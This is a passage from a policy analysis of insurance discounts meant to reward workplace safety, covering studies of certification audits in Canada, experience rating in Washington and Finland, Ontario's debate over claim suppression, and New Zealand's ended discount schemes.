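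Some results suggest that luck does not fully explain the improvement. Chance affects small employers most because a single serious injury can multiply their loss ratio. Regression to the mean should therefore have given them the largest gains, but four of the five size groups improved by about the same amount. Mahler and Blomstrom warn, however, that each group may be too small to support firm conclusions. Employers that stayed for a second year also ended up with a loss ratio below the market average, whereas regression to the mean would bring them back toward their own usual level, which for employers in the pool is normally above the market's. But the employers that stayed may have been the more successful ones. Claims from those that left after a year grew more costly over time than claims from those that stayed.

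Comparing participants with other employers in the pool seems fairer, since both groups had poor records. The non-participants improved the least of any group that Mahler and Blomstrom studied. But the data were biased in the programme's favour, because Mahler and Blomstrom identified pool employers by who was in the pool about two years after the policy year under study. An employer that had improved and found an ordinary insurer by then would be missing from the comparison, leaving mostly employers that had not improved.

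The programme probably reduced claim costs, but by less than 30%, and some of the savings came from getting injured people back to work sooner rather than from preventing injuries. The same bias could affect the credits, because a loss management firm that recruits clients just after a bad year will appear to reduce their losses whatever advice it gives. Comparing each client's later losses with its average over several earlier years would remove much of this bias.

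### Certificates of Recognition in British Columbia and Alberta

In Canada, a public body in each province provides workers' compensation, so researchers can often get claims data for nearly every insured firm. British Columbia's insurer, WorkSafeBC, began offering a Certificate of Recognition to construction firms in 2003 and opened it to all industries in 2006. To get a certificate, a firm needs a health and safety management system, which means written policies and routines for tasks such as identifying hazards, training workers and investigating accidents. The firm must also pass an audit, in which the auditor reads documents, interviews people and observes some of the work. Certified firms can receive a 10% rebate on their basic premium.

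Alberta's version dates from the mid-1990s. Its rebate can reach 20%, but only if a certified firm also keeps its claim costs below a target, so it combines a practice-based discount with experience rating. An outside auditor visits every three years, and the firm audits itself in the two years between.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (2016) describes an early difference-in-differences analysis of 5,106 certified firms and about 205,000 others in British Columbia. Certified firms had 12% to 17% lower rates of serious injuries involving time off work. The reduction was 12% to 16% in construction and 16% to 21% in forestry, but small in manufacturing and absent in transportation and warehousing. Claims for medical care alone did not fall.

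Christopher McLeod, who led the study, said it showed that the audit could identify firms with a lower risk of injury, but not that certification had made them safer.

His team later repeated the analysis with data up to 2016 and a better comparison group. *The effectiveness of COR in preventing work injury* (McLeod, 2019) compares 5,224 certified firms with 4,334 others matched by size, industry and premium rate. The construction news service ConstructConnect reported average reductions of 12% for injuries causing disability or death and 11% for serious injuries. But manufacturing, where the first analysis had found little effect, now showed one of the largest, along with forestry. Construction showed an effect only after 2009, and transportation still showed none. The overall reduction therefore looks fairly stable, but the results for individual industries changed too much between analyses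 to be a basis for setting discounts.

In a larger study in Alberta, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification*, McLeod and Macpherson (2024) matched 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 others and followed them from 2000 to 2015. After certification, the rate of injuries that kept a worker off the job beyond the day of the accident fell by 14% relative to the comparison firms. The rate of all disabling injuries, which also includes injuries that led to lighter duties but no time off, fell by only 3%.

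*An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018), the full report on the same data, reports that lost-time injuries fell by 25% in manufacturing, 21% in trade, 20% in transportation and 9% in construction, but not in oil and gas or forestry. The overall reduction was 14% when firms were matched on size, industry and premium rate. Without matching it would have been 21%, so a third of that larger figure came from comparing unlike firms. Matching may still have left some of this bias.

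The gap between lost-time and other disabling injuries was widest in the early years.

| Period | Lost-time injuries | Disabling injuries without lost time | All disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | −12% | +47% | +4% |
| 2006–2010 | −12% | +28% | −2% |
| 2011–2015 | −21% | −2% | −13% |

In the first period, certified firms recorded fewer injuries that led to time off, many more that led to lighter duties, and no fewer in total. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues suggest that injuries may have become less severe, or that firms may have become better at finding lighter work for injured employees who would otherwise have taken time off. Finding lighter work saves the insurer money and can help the worker, but it does not prevent injuries. By 2011 to 2015, the total number of disabling injuries had also fallen, so a change in how firms handled injuries cannot explain that whole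 reduction.

The certified and comparison firms may also not have been well matched. Even before they were certified, the certified firms had a 58% higher rate of disabling injuries without lost time than the comparison firms. They had apparently been managing injuries differently from the start. And because Alberta's rebate depends on claim costs, certified firms had an extra reason to avoid recording claims.

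McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues repeat the earlier caution that certification may have been a marker of safety practices a firm already had, and that those practices may have driven the later improvement. Certification would still be useful to an insurer deciding whom to charge less, but this possibility would matter much more to a government paying the rebate to prevent injuries.

Even if certification prevents injuries, the rebate may not be why firms seek it. Large construction and oil companies in Alberta accept bids only from certified contractors, and many general contractors in British Columbia have similar rules. Losing access to contracts can cost a firm far more than losing a 10% rebate. None of the studies compares firms that faced different rebates, so they estimate the effect of certification, not of the discount.

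Alberta firms with ten or fewer employees could get a certificate through an easier route, in which they assessed themselves and the industry association that issued the certificate reviewed the result. Almost half of these assessments scored 100%. Certification had little or no effect on injuries at these firms, and those with higher scores did not have fewer injuries. Easy marking may not be the only reason, since small firms also have less money and expertise to run a formal safety system.

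### Which audit items predict injuries

An audit can be worth a discount even if it does not change behaviour, provided that firms with better scores have fewer injuries. McLeod tested whether they do for the audit that the British Columbia Construction Safety Alliance uses. The audit awards up to 321 points across 14 elements, and a firm needs 80% to pass.

Firms that barely passed the audit had clearly higher injury rates than firms that scored 96% to 100%, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). A flat rebate for passing rewards both groups equally, whereas a graded one would give the weaker firms a reason to improve. But certified firms' scores all fall within a narrow range, and firms differed little on some elements of the audit. If nearly every firm gets full marks for having a written policy,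 an insurer cannot use those marks to tell firms apart.

For each element, McLeod compared injury rates at the lowest-scoring firms with those at better-scoring firms. The right-hand column below illustrates how an insurer could use the results to change the weights.

| Audit element | Current share of score | Serious injury rate, lowest scorers | Short-term disability rate, lowest scorers | Illustrative new share |
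|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations and reporting | 9.3% | +53% | +51% | 14.7% |
| Hazard assessment and control | 12.5% | +28% | +49% | 13.6% |
| Training and communication | 14.3% | +19% | +41% | 12.9% |
| Records and statistics | 5.6% | +23% | +29% | 7.8% |
| Emergency preparedness | 8.7% | +30% | +21% | 9.3% |
| Preventative maintenance | 3.7% | +18% | +20% | 5.5% |
| Inspections | 9.3% | +10% | +19% | 7.5% |
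| Legislation | 3.7% | +13% | +29% | 5.9% |
| Joint health and safety committee | 5.9% | +33% | −6% | 5.6% |
| Health and safety policy | 8.4% | +14% | +4% | 5.9% |
| Safe job procedures | 5.0% | +15% | +4% | 4.3% |
| Personal protective equipment | 5.6% | −10% | +13% | 3.1% |
| Company rules | 2.8% | −3% | +3% | 1.4% |
| Safe work practices | 5.0% | +4% | −7% | 2.5% |

The first six elements are the only ones for which the lowest scorers had at least 18% more injuries on both measures, yet these elements carry only 54% of the points. Each element's initial share is the average of its two injury figures, with a negative average counted as zero, divided by the total for all elements. This gives investigations 20%. The new share is the midpoint between the initial share and the current one, because the estimates are uncertain and a large change could be a mistake.

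Suppose one firm gets half marks on investigations, another gets half marks on its safety policy, and both get full marks on everything else. They score 95.3% and 95.8% under the current weights but 92.7% and 97.0% under the new weights, a gap wide enough that a graded discount could differ between them.

An insurer with the underlying data could improve on this by estimating the effects of all the elements together. Firms that are weak on one element are often weak on others, so separate estimates can count the same weakness several times. The insurer should also test the new weights on injuries from later years that it did not use to set them.

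However, how well an audit element predicts injuries is a poor guide to whether it prevents them. A firm with few accidents has few investigations to get wrong, so good marks for investigations may partly result from having few injuries. Scores for protective equipment predict almost nothing, but that could be because nearly every certified firm already provides it. If an insurer stopped giving points for it, some firms might provide less, so a minimum requirement would be safer than a small weight. McLeod found some evidence that firms scoring below 80% on an individual element have more injuries, which also supports setting a minimum for each of the most important elements.

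Firms would also respond to the new weights. Once investigations carry more points, a consultant can sell a template that makes investigation reports look thorough, and the score will then predict claims less well. An insurer would have to keep checking its audit scores against new claims.

Who carries out the audit also seems to matter. Among construction firms, outside auditors' scores were strongly and consistently related to injury rates, while scores from firms' own auditors had a much weaker relationship. A firm that audits itself can award points for a routine it does not follow, and it may miss its own weaknesses. Insurers should therefore base discounts on outside audits.

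Even outside audits do not always predict injuries. *Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data* (Robson, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2017) examined Workwell, an Ontario audit with 122 items grouped into 17 elements. Scores from a sample of 1,240 firms generally did not predict later claims. An insurer cannot assume that a detailed audit measures risk just because a similar one does elsewhere.

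### Ontario's rebate during the pandemic

In November 2019, Ontario's Workplace Safety and Insurance Board launched the Health and Safety Excellence program, which gives employers rebates for completing safety topics rather than for passing a single audit. An employer signs up with an approved adviser, chooses from a list of topics (now 41), and has up to a year to put them into practice and have the work validated. The board has paid out more than $102 million since then, according to The Safety Mag's *Five years of data shows Ontario safety program is cutting injuries* (2026).

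Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, studied 1,680 firms that enrolled between November 2019 and March 2021. They matched each firm with one that had not enrolled by the end of 2024, based on industry, size, experience of an earlier safety programme, and whether the firm had any past lost-time claims. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how lost-time injury rates changed in the two groups between the three years before enrolment and up to four years after it.

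COVID-19 arrived within months of the programme's launch. Workers who caught it on the job could claim compensation, but most of the programme's topics had little to do with the disease. Sivaraj and colleagues therefore analysed the data with and without COVID-19 claims.

| Participants | Change in all lost-time claims (95% confidence interval) | Change without COVID-19 claims (95% confidence interval) |
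|---|---|---|
| Enrolled by March 2020 | +3% (−10 to +17) | −9% (−16 to 0) |
| Enrolled April 2020 to March 2021 | −11% (−24 to +3) | −11% (−18 to −2) |
| Manufacturing | −17% (−28 to −4) | −19% (−32 to −4) |
| Services | −8% (−19 to +5) | −9% (−19 to +2) |
| Construction | −3% (−22 to +20) | −9% (−24 to +9) |
| Healthcare | +13% (−6 to +37) | +11% (−5 to +29) |

With COVID-19 claims included, neither enrolment group shows a clear effect. In the first year after enrolment, the early group had about 23% more claims than expected, compared with 5% fewer with COVID-19 claims excluded. Excluding them is reasonable for judging whether the programme prevents ordinary injuries. But Sivaraj and colleagues suggest that some firms enrolled or made quick progress because their workers were especially exposed to the virus. If so, those firms differed from the comparison firms in a way that matching missed.

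Leaving out these claims does not remove the pandemic's other effects. The researchers did not have monthly staffing figures for each firm, so they estimated them from yearly earnings and the average pattern in the firm's industry. If participants sent more of their staff home than similar firms did, they would have had fewer accidents for reasons unrelated to the programme.

Manufacturing has the strongest result. The reduction in claims is about the same with or without COVID-19 claims, and it grew over time, reaching 26% in the fourth year when those claims are excluded. Factories have more stable working conditions than building sites, which may make written routines easier to follow. Studies in Alberta and the later analysis in British Columbia also found large effects in manufacturing. In healthcare, claims in the fourth year were 41% higher than expected with COVID-19 included and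 22% higher without it, though the 22% increase could be due to chance.

Firms that had not taken part in the board's earlier safety programme had 16% fewer lost-time injuries than expected by the fourth year, while past participants showed no clear reduction. This difference is consistent with real prevention, because newcomers had more to learn, but it does not rule out self-selection.

Firms that completed topics did no better than enrolled firms in general, which weakens the evidence that completing topics matters. Firms that finished at least one set had 9% fewer lost-time injuries, excluding COVID-19, which Sivaraj and colleagues describe as a stronger signal than enrolment alone. But the reductions for all enrolled firms were 9% and 11%. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, firms that followed the rules did noticeably better than those that did not.

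As in Alberta, some of the reduction may reflect better claims handling. Sivaraj and colleagues note that firms may have learned to keep injured people at work on other tasks, which would turn a lost-time claim into one without lost time. They did not analyse claims without lost time, so they could not check whether those rose.

Among firms of different sizes, those with at least 100 employees had the clearest reduction, with 8% fewer lost-time injuries when COVID-19 claims were excluded. The estimates for smaller firms, which make up 97% of the board's customers, were too imprecise to show an effect. The board has since created a recommended path through the programme for small businesses and split the basic topics into smaller steps. Rod Cook, the board's vice president of health and safety services, estimates that the programme reaches 5% to 10% of Ontario businesses.

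## Workplace discounts for having few claims, and injuries that go unreported

Many workplace insurers also use experience rating, basing each employer's premium on its own past claims. This avoids one weakness of audits, because an impressive safety manual does not lower the premium by itself. But insurers count claims rather than injuries, and what an employer does after an accident partly determines whether the injury leads to a claim and how much the claim costs.

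### How one claim changes a premium

Washington State's Department of Labor & Industries, which runs the state's workers' compensation insurance, publishes its whole premium calculation. It compares an employer's claim costs over three years with the costs it would expect for the same hours of work in the same trade. The result is the employer's experience factor, which the department multiplies by the base rate for the trade. An employer with a factor of 0.8 pays 20% less than the base rate.

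A small firm's clean record may be mere luck, so the department gives it less weight than a large firm's. The department's *WSR 25-24-041* (2025) sets this formula for 2026:

experience factor = (credible primary loss + credible excess loss) / expected loss.

The primary loss is the first part of each claim's cost, including all of any claim below $28,180. The excess loss is the rest, which is less useful for predicting future claims. Each "credible" loss is a weighted average of the employer's actual and expected losses.

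A wood-framing firm with three full-time workers, who together work 5,760 hours a year, has expected losses of about $23,650 over three years. For a firm that size, actual primary losses get a weight of 45% and actual excess losses 7%. If the firm has no claims, the formula gives it a factor of 0.77, but the claim-free discount caps the factor at 0.68.

An employer can have injuries, and even claims, and still count as "claim-free." The department's *Earning the Claim-Free Discount* explains that an employer keeps the discount if its claims involved only medical costs, but loses it if the insurer pays for lost wages, permanent disability or death. Suppose one of the framers hurts his back, and the claim costs $5,000, including some lost wages. This adds $5,000 × 0.45 / $23,650, or about 0.095, to the 0.77 from the formula, and the cap no longer applies. The factor would rise to 0.87 if the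 department didn't generally limit increases to 25% a year.

The table shows what different outcomes would cost the firm if its hours and the 2026 rates stayed the same and it had no other claims.

| Outcome | Experience factor in successive years | Extra premium paid by the employer |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 0.68 | None |
| $5,000 claim, medical costs only | 0.68 | None |
| $5,000 claim, including lost wages | 0.85, 0.87, 0.87 | About $12,000 |
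| Death | 0.85, 1.06, 1.33, 1.00, 0.75 | About $35,000 |

The firm's workers would pay about another $2,200 after the back injury, because Washington workers pay half of some parts of the premium, according to *L&I adopts 4.9% average increase in workers' comp rate for 2026*. Employer and workers together would therefore pay almost three times what the claim cost. (Average rates will rise by a further 4.9% in January, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Washington Approves 4.9% Workers' Comp Rate Increase for 2027* (2026).)

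For a firm this small, the first payment for lost wages matters far more than how badly the worker is hurt. A death costs the employer only about three times as much as the back injury, and no more in the first year, because the 25% limit applies to both. The limit protects small firms from ruinous increases, but it also weakens their financial reason to focus on the worst hazards.

About 80% of Washington businesses qualify for the claim-free discount, but together they pay only 20% of all premiums, according to the department's *Calculations for experience factors*. Most of them are small.

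### Ways to keep the discount

The framing firm can save its $12,000 by preventing the back injury, for example by using a hoist for heavy beams. It can also save the money after the injury happens.

An employer can limit a claim to medical costs by bringing the injured worker back on light duty before the insurer has paid for any lost wages. Washington generally doesn't pay lost wages for the first three days off work, which gives the employer time to do this. The worker can benefit by keeping a full wage and staying in touch with the job, but may also end up sitting in an office with nothing to do or lifting again too soon.

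The employer can instead pay the worker's full salary during recovery at home. This does not affect the experience factor, according to the department's *Injury Claims Management and Prevention* (2019), and the department advises small businesses to consider it. If the framer earns $1,200 a week, two weeks at home cost the firm $2,400, a fifth of the extra premium. The worker loses no pay, but a two-week injury then looks like a minor one in the record that sets the premium.

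Employers can also contest a claim by protesting the department's decision within 60 days. Some challenges are justified, since people occasionally claim for injuries that happened at home, but an employer can also use a protest to delay a valid claim or wear down the person who filed it.

Finally, the employer can persuade the worker not to file. The department tells employers not to discourage claims and cites the relevant state law. But employers also learn what makes a claim count against them. The Association of Washington Cities (2017) showed its members that a claim with $2,800 of medical costs would not count at all, but that adding $20 of lost wages would make the whole $2,820 count.

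### A discount for Finnish farmers

Rautiainen, Ledolter and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Premium Discount on Workers' Compensation Claims in Agriculture in Finland*, tried to work out how much of a fall in claims came from prevention and how much from injuries going unreported. They studied a compulsory national scheme for self-employed farmers, which also covers some fishermen, reindeer herders and paid family members. Most of these people are their own employer, so nobody else has a reason to stop them from claiming, but they can still decide that a small claim is not worth losing the discount.

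The discount began on 1 July 1997. Farmers earned 10% off their premium for a year without a compensated claim, and another 10% for each further year, up to 50%. Each claim reduced the discount by 10 percentage points, but the premium never rose above the base level. Farmers did not have to adopt any safety practice, take a course or let anyone inspect the farm.

Rautiainen and colleagues analysed records of 132,134 injury claims from 1990 to 2003 using an interrupted time series, which estimates how far a rate shifts at a known date after allowing for its usual pattern. Their model accounted for seasons and for the tendency of one month's rate to resemble the next. It also accounted for a new sickness insurance policy in 1991, a higher minimum farm size in 1994 and Finland's entry into the European Union in 1995. They used claims per 10,000 insured people because the number insured halved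 over the period.

After the discount began, the overall claim rate fell by 10.2%. The researchers then grouped the claims by how many days the injury kept the farmer from working. They reasoned that a farmer might not bother to report a cut finger but would almost certainly report a broken leg. Claims should therefore fall at every level of severity if the discount prevented injuries, but only for minor injuries if it just discouraged reporting.

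| Days of disability | Average monthly claims per 10,000 insured | Change after the discount | t-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | −16.3% | −3.33 |
| 1–6 | 6.3 | −14.1% | −1.96 |
| 7–13 | 13.6 | −19.5% | −2.69 |
| 14–29 | 12.0 | −8.4% | −1.70 |
| 30–89 | 8.8 | +0.1% | +0.01 |
| 90–364 | 2.6 | −11.7% | −1.19 |
| 365 or more | 0.5 | +17.9% | +1.10 |
| All claims | 49.1 | −10.2% | −1.78 |

(The t-ratio is the estimated change divided by its standard error. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance.)

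The results don't fit either prediction neatly. Claims fell clearly only for injuries with less than 30 days of disability, which suggests under-reporting. But under-reporting should have reduced claims most for injuries with no lost time, and the largest fall was for injuries that kept farmers off work for 7 to 13 days.

Farmers also had little financial reason to hide injuries of that length. One claim kept a farmer's discount 10 percentage points lower for five years, which cost half of one year's premium in total. Rautiainen and colleagues put this at 0.39% of a year's income in 1996 and 0.65% in 2004. The shortest disability the scheme normally compensated was three days, for which it paid 0.83% of a year's income. For 14 to 29 days it paid between 3.9% and 8.1%. A farmer who didn't report a three-week injury would therefore have lost several times more in compensation than they saved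 on premiums.

They concluded that under-reporting probably contributed to the fall, and that some real prevention may have too. The financial argument is weaker for the shortest absences than they suggest, because their 2004 figure appears to leave out a fixed fee of about €43 in the premium. With the fee included, losing the discount cost the average farmer about 0.8% of income, almost the same as three days of benefit. For absences of a week or more, the argument clearly holds.

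It also assumes that farmers knew what the discount was worth. Rautiainen and colleagues point out that most Finns know a similar but more valuable discount from car insurance, so farmers may have overestimated this one. Some may also have hoped that a clean record would help them negotiate other insurance.

Claims for serious injuries (90 to 364 days) fell by 12%, slightly more than claims overall, but such injuries are so rare that chance could explain the drop. Prevention might also affect some injuries more than others, since minor injuries such as cuts and sprains rose in summer, while severe ones such as fractures occurred all year.

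Even the overall fall is uncertain. Rautiainen and colleagues call it significant at the 5% level, but a t-ratio of −1.78 meets that standard only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall in claims. In the more usual two-sided test, a change this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The study also had no comparison group of farmers without the discount, so other changes in Finnish farming around 1997 could have affected the result.

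### What firms do when their claims set the price

Employers have more at stake than the Finnish farmers did, and more ways to respond. *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices* (Thomason and Pozzebon, 2002) examined the practices of about 450 Quebec firms in 1995. Firms with experience-rated premiums took more measures to prevent injury and disease than other firms, after adjustment for size and risk. They also managed claims more aggressively, for example by hastening rehabilitation and challenging claims. High-wage firms tended to focus more on safety, and low-wage firms on managing claims.

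This evidence is useful because it covers employers' conduct as well as claims. It suggests that employers respond to experience rating in both ways at once, so researchers who find fewer claims at experience-rated firms cannot attribute the whole difference to either response. But Thomason and Pozzebon compared different firms at one time, and they may not have been able to adjust for every difference between experience-rated firms and the others.

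*Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) found moderate evidence, from six studies, that introducing experience rating is associated with fewer injuries. It also found moderate evidence, from seven studies, that making premiums more sensitive to claims is associated with fewer and less severe injuries. However, studies that count claims cannot rule out that some claims were suppressed.

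In 2004, Ontario's workers' compensation board made premiums much more sensitive to claims for all firms in its main experience-rating programme. Tompa's group studied the change in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, using data on 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. After the change, claims fell on all seven of the study's measures, including permanent impairments, which are harder to hide than sprains.

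But claims were already falling before 2004, and the reductions followed that trend. The change also applied to every firm at once, so there were no unaffected firms for comparison. The effects appeared for only some kinds of claim, which differed by period, and this led the researchers to suggest that firms may have concentrated on managing claims and costs.

### Counting the injuries that never become claims

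Researchers can estimate under-reporting by finding injured people through a survey or medical records and checking how many filed claims. In a Finnish survey from 1986, described by Rautiainen and colleagues, about a quarter of farm injuries that needed professional medical care did not appear in the claims data. Four-fifths of the unclaimed injuries caused no disability. Rautiainen and colleagues also cite research in which workers filed claims for 23% to 63% of cases of carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful compression of a nerve in the wrist, and for 12% to 47% of sprains and strains.

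Such gaps show that claims are a poor count of injuries, but not that experience rating causes the difference. The Finnish survey took place eleven years before the discount existed. People fail to claim because the injury seems trivial, the forms are tedious or they do not realise their work caused it. To measure the effect of experience rating, a study would have to compare the share of injuries reported at similar firms with and without it, or before and after a change like Ontario's.

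Deaths are a better test of prevention because employers can rarely hide them. Around 1990, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that job deaths in the United States would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation. This supports the idea that employers take more care when injuries cost them money. But the estimate covers workers' compensation as a whole, so it does not show how many deaths experience rating prevents.

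An insurer also has to decide how much a death should count. The cost of a death claim depends mainly on how many survivors the worker had and how old they are, so a death can cost an insurer very little if the worker had no family. Washington therefore counts every death at the average cost, according to the department's *Experience Rating*. In Ontario, a labour federation complained that the board paid rebates to employers found guilty of safety offences, even after deaths and injuries. The board called the federation's report inaccurate (Cottrill 2014, *WSIB calls labour group's report inaccurate*).

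### The dispute in Ontario

Harry Arthurs had already given Ontario's government and its compensation board a detailed warning about claim suppression in *Funding Fairness* (2012), the report of the WSIB Funding Review. At the time, the board's three experience-rating programmes covered more than 120,000 employers, about half of those registered with it. Over the 15 years before 2010, the board paid out $2.5 billion more in rebates than it collected in surcharges.

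Arthurs heard roughly 50 first- and second-hand accounts of employers suppressing claims or mistreating injured workers. Workers said that employers had offered them inducements not to report an injury, threatened their jobs, or told them to say that the accident had happened elsewhere. Others said employers had called them back to do pointless work, then dismissed them once it was too late to secure their claim. In one case, the employer confirmed that it had made false statements to the board about an injury, for which it lost its rebate and paid a surcharge.

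The other accounts were uncorroborated, and employers fairly replied that 50 cases were a tiny fraction of Ontario's accidents. Arthurs also reports that the board investigated 153 employers in 2009 and 2010 for suppressing or misreporting claims, and courts convicted 49. But the board did not audit employers to look for suppression, and it prosecuted only when it expected to prove intent. It also issued about 4,500 small penalties in 2010 for missing, late or inaccurate reports, though these failures were not necessarily deliberate suppression. Arthurs cites a 2002 study suggesting that as many as 40% of workplace accidents went unreported, but he does not blame employers for all of them.

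Convictions were too rare to deter much. If 5% of the experience-rated employers were hiding claims, each of those employers had about a 0.4% chance of conviction in a year. The maximum corporate fine was then $100,000, so the expected fine was at most about $400 a year. Arthurs recommended a maximum of $500,000, which would raise the expected fine to only about $2,000, so his proposals for finding hidden claims matter more. He wanted the board to audit employers at random, use software to flag suspiciously rapid improvements, and record workers' complaints. He also wanted the law to protect whistleblowers.

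Arthurs also proposed letting the board impose penalties of up to three times an employer's annual premium without going to court. For a firm like the Washington framers, which pays about $17,600 a year, the maximum would be about $53,000. At that penalty, reporting the back injury would cost less than hiding it if the chance of detection was above about one in five. Few insurers could detect that large a share of hidden injuries by waiting for complaints.

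Employers defended experience rating mainly as fair, arguing that a firm whose workers are often hurt costs the system more, and that without experience rating its safer competitors would pay part of that cost. Washington makes the same argument, and adds that past claims help predict future costs. Ontario's employers also noted that claims had fallen sharply since experience rating began there in 1984, though workers replied that many other things had changed too. Some employers accepted that abuse occurred but thought the board could fix it without abandoning experience rating.

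The fairness argument does not depend on whether experience rating prevents injuries. But Ontario's law gave the programmes the narrower purpose of encouraging employers to reduce injuries and help people return to work. A consultants' review for Arthurs found modest evidence that experience rating reduces accidents, but many of the same studies also concluded that it probably encourages suppression.

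Arthurs described the board's position as "something of a moral crisis", because its system almost certainly led some employers to suppress claims and the board was doing little to stop this. In *Experience Rating*, a summary of his findings, he still judged that there was not enough evidence to justify abolishing the programmes. He recommended keeping them only if the board actively policed abuse and could show that they worked, and ending them if the board did not commit to reform within a year. He also suggested admitting only employers that already took part in a practice-based programme, as Newfoundland and Labrador did, and trying a redesigned version in one industry first, with an end date if it failed.

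## Five safety discounts that New Zealand decided to end

New Zealand has tried several kinds of safety discount through one public insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC). ACC covers everyone in the country for accidental injuries, whoever was at fault, and injured people give up the right to sue for compensation. Employers and self-employed people pay a compulsory Work levy for work injuries, and vehicle owners pay another levy for road injuries. The levies work like premiums, so ACC can discount them.

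Since 2016, ACC and the government have decided to end five discounts.

| Scheme | What earned the discount | End | Evidence on injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace Safety Discount | A small firm showing that it managed hazards | Closed to new members after March 2017 | ACC reviews found too little improvement |
| Workplace Safety Management Practices | Passing a safety audit | Closed to new members after March 2017 | ACC reviews found too little improvement |
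| Vehicle Risk Rating | Owning a model of car with a good safety rating | July 2019 | None for or against |
| No Claims Discount | Three years without a death or a claim for lost wages | April 2026 | A 2015 evaluation found little sign of benefit |
| Fleet Saver | Passing an audit of a truck fleet's safety | Closed to new entrants in July 2025, ends in 2029 | Two 2019 reviews found no effect on claims |

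The case against the No Claims Discount is the strongest, because its design left small firms with little to gain from being safer. ACC also had evidence against the two workplace schemes and Fleet Saver, but its public explanations omit the comparisons needed to judge that evidence. Vehicle Risk Rating seems never to have been properly tested.

### Audits for employers

The Workplace Safety Discount was for businesses with up to ten full-time workers, according to Building Today's *Small construction businesses eligible for ACC discount*. A business had to show that it had identified its hazards and thought about how to manage them, and that it had staff with experience of safety and emergency procedures. Auditors checked the applications, but only some businesses had to have a phone or site audit, according to PlaceMakers' *Cash for being health and safety conscious*. For the rest, the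 discount depended largely on what they wrote on the form.

Workplace Safety Management Practices required a fuller audit and offered a discount of up to 20%. The NZ Herald pointed out that a company could receive this discount while paying a surcharge for having more accidents than similar firms. One such company might just have been unlucky, but ACC could have checked by comparing average injury rates at firms with different audit results, as McLeod did in British Columbia.

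ACC (2016) said it would close both schemes because customers found them burdensome and inflexible, and because several years of reviews had shown they were not reducing injuries and claims as intended. It gave no figures. ACC (2018) added that the schemes did not fit the country's new workplace safety law, which would have been a reason to replace them even if they had prevented injuries.

The New Zealand Council of Trade Unions' *ACC Levy Consultation 2017/18, 18/19* (2016) called the discount schemes "poorly designed and ineffectual". The unions wanted ACC to replace them with better measures of safety practice and better audits rather than rely more heavily on claims.

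In a discussion that Rebecca Telfer started on the New Zealand forum Safeguard, safety professionals remembered the larger scheme differently. One had seen companies put more work into audit documents than into daily safety, and documents "found" to satisfy an auditor. The same person described an auditor who noticed a hazard but did not report it, because ACC regarded that as consulting. Another recalled that auditors visited the worksite, compared what people did with what the company claimed, and gave useful advice. A third described a company that appointed its first national safety manager and saved $750,000 in levies when it reached the top level. These are only recollections, but they suggest that a discount that large can change what a company spends on safety, whether or not it prevents injuries.

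*How to use programme theory to evaluate the effectiveness of schemes* (Olsen, Legg and Hasle, 2012) used the Workplace Safety Discount in farming to illustrate how researchers could study such programmes. It noted that few safety programmes for small businesses had been rigorously evaluated.

### Lower levies for safer cars

Under Vehicle Risk Rating, which began in 2015, the levy on a car depended on the safety rating of its make and model. At the launch, the Motor Trade Association (MTA) complained that anomalies in the ratings confused manufacturers, dealers and buyers.

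In December 2018, ACC Minister Iain Lees-Galloway announced that the scheme would end. According to RNZ's *ACC lowers work levy, scraps vehicle risk rating* (2018), he gave three reasons: it was hard to administer, there was no evidence that it prevented injuries or encouraged people to buy safer cars, and it cost poorer families more because they could not afford the best-rated cars.

The scheme probably affected few purchases. An owner could get a lower levy only by changing cars, and ACC was proposing to cut the average vehicle levy to about NZ$130 for 2016/17. Even a 50% discount would have saved only about NZ$65 a year, which is little compared with the price of a car. The lack of evidence does not rule out an effect, however, and ACC could have looked for one by comparing sales of similar models with different levies, before and after the scheme began.

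### The No Claims Discount and luck at small firms

The No Claims Discount began in 2011 for self-employed people and businesses that paid less than NZ$10,000 a year in Work levies. They got 10% off if, over three years, none of their workers had died in an accident at work or received weekly compensation from ACC for lost wages. If ACC had paid up to 70 days of compensation, the levy stayed the same. If it had paid more than 70 days, or a worker had died, the levy rose by 10%.

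The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which advises the government on ACC, recommended ending the scheme. MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) on the discount reports that 179,000 businesses qualified for the scheme and 93% of them received the 10% discount.

MBIE gives the example of a small manufacturer of machine parts with a wage bill of NZ$500,000. It pays a levy of 55 cents per NZ$100 of wages, or NZ$2,750 a year, so the discount saves it NZ$275. The firm has to pay the first week of an injured worker's compensation. Even for someone working 40 hours a week on the minimum wage of NZ$23.15 an hour, this costs 80% of their weekly pay, or NZ$740.80. MBIE concludes that the firm already has a stronger financial reason to prevent injuries than the discount provides.

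This comparison understates the discount, which depends on a three-year record. One claim would therefore cost the firm NZ$275 a year for three years, or NZ$825 in total, slightly more than the week's compensation.

The discount was still a weak incentive, because such claims are rare at small firms. ACC reports an average of 0.07 lost-time claims per business per year, or one every 14 years. If claims occur at random at a steady yearly rate r, the chance of none in three years is e^(−3r). The table applies this formula to the manufacturer, ignoring the 10% surcharge for the worst records.

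| Average claims per year | Chance of no claims in three years | Average discount per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 90% | NZ$248 |
| 0.07 | 81% | NZ$223 |
| 0.14 | 66% | NZ$181 |

If the firm halved its claim rate from 0.14 to 0.07, it would gain an average of NZ$42 a year from the discount and save about NZ$52 a year in first-week compensation. A NZ$500 machine guard that achieved this would take about 12 years to pay for itself through the discount alone, or about five years with both savings.

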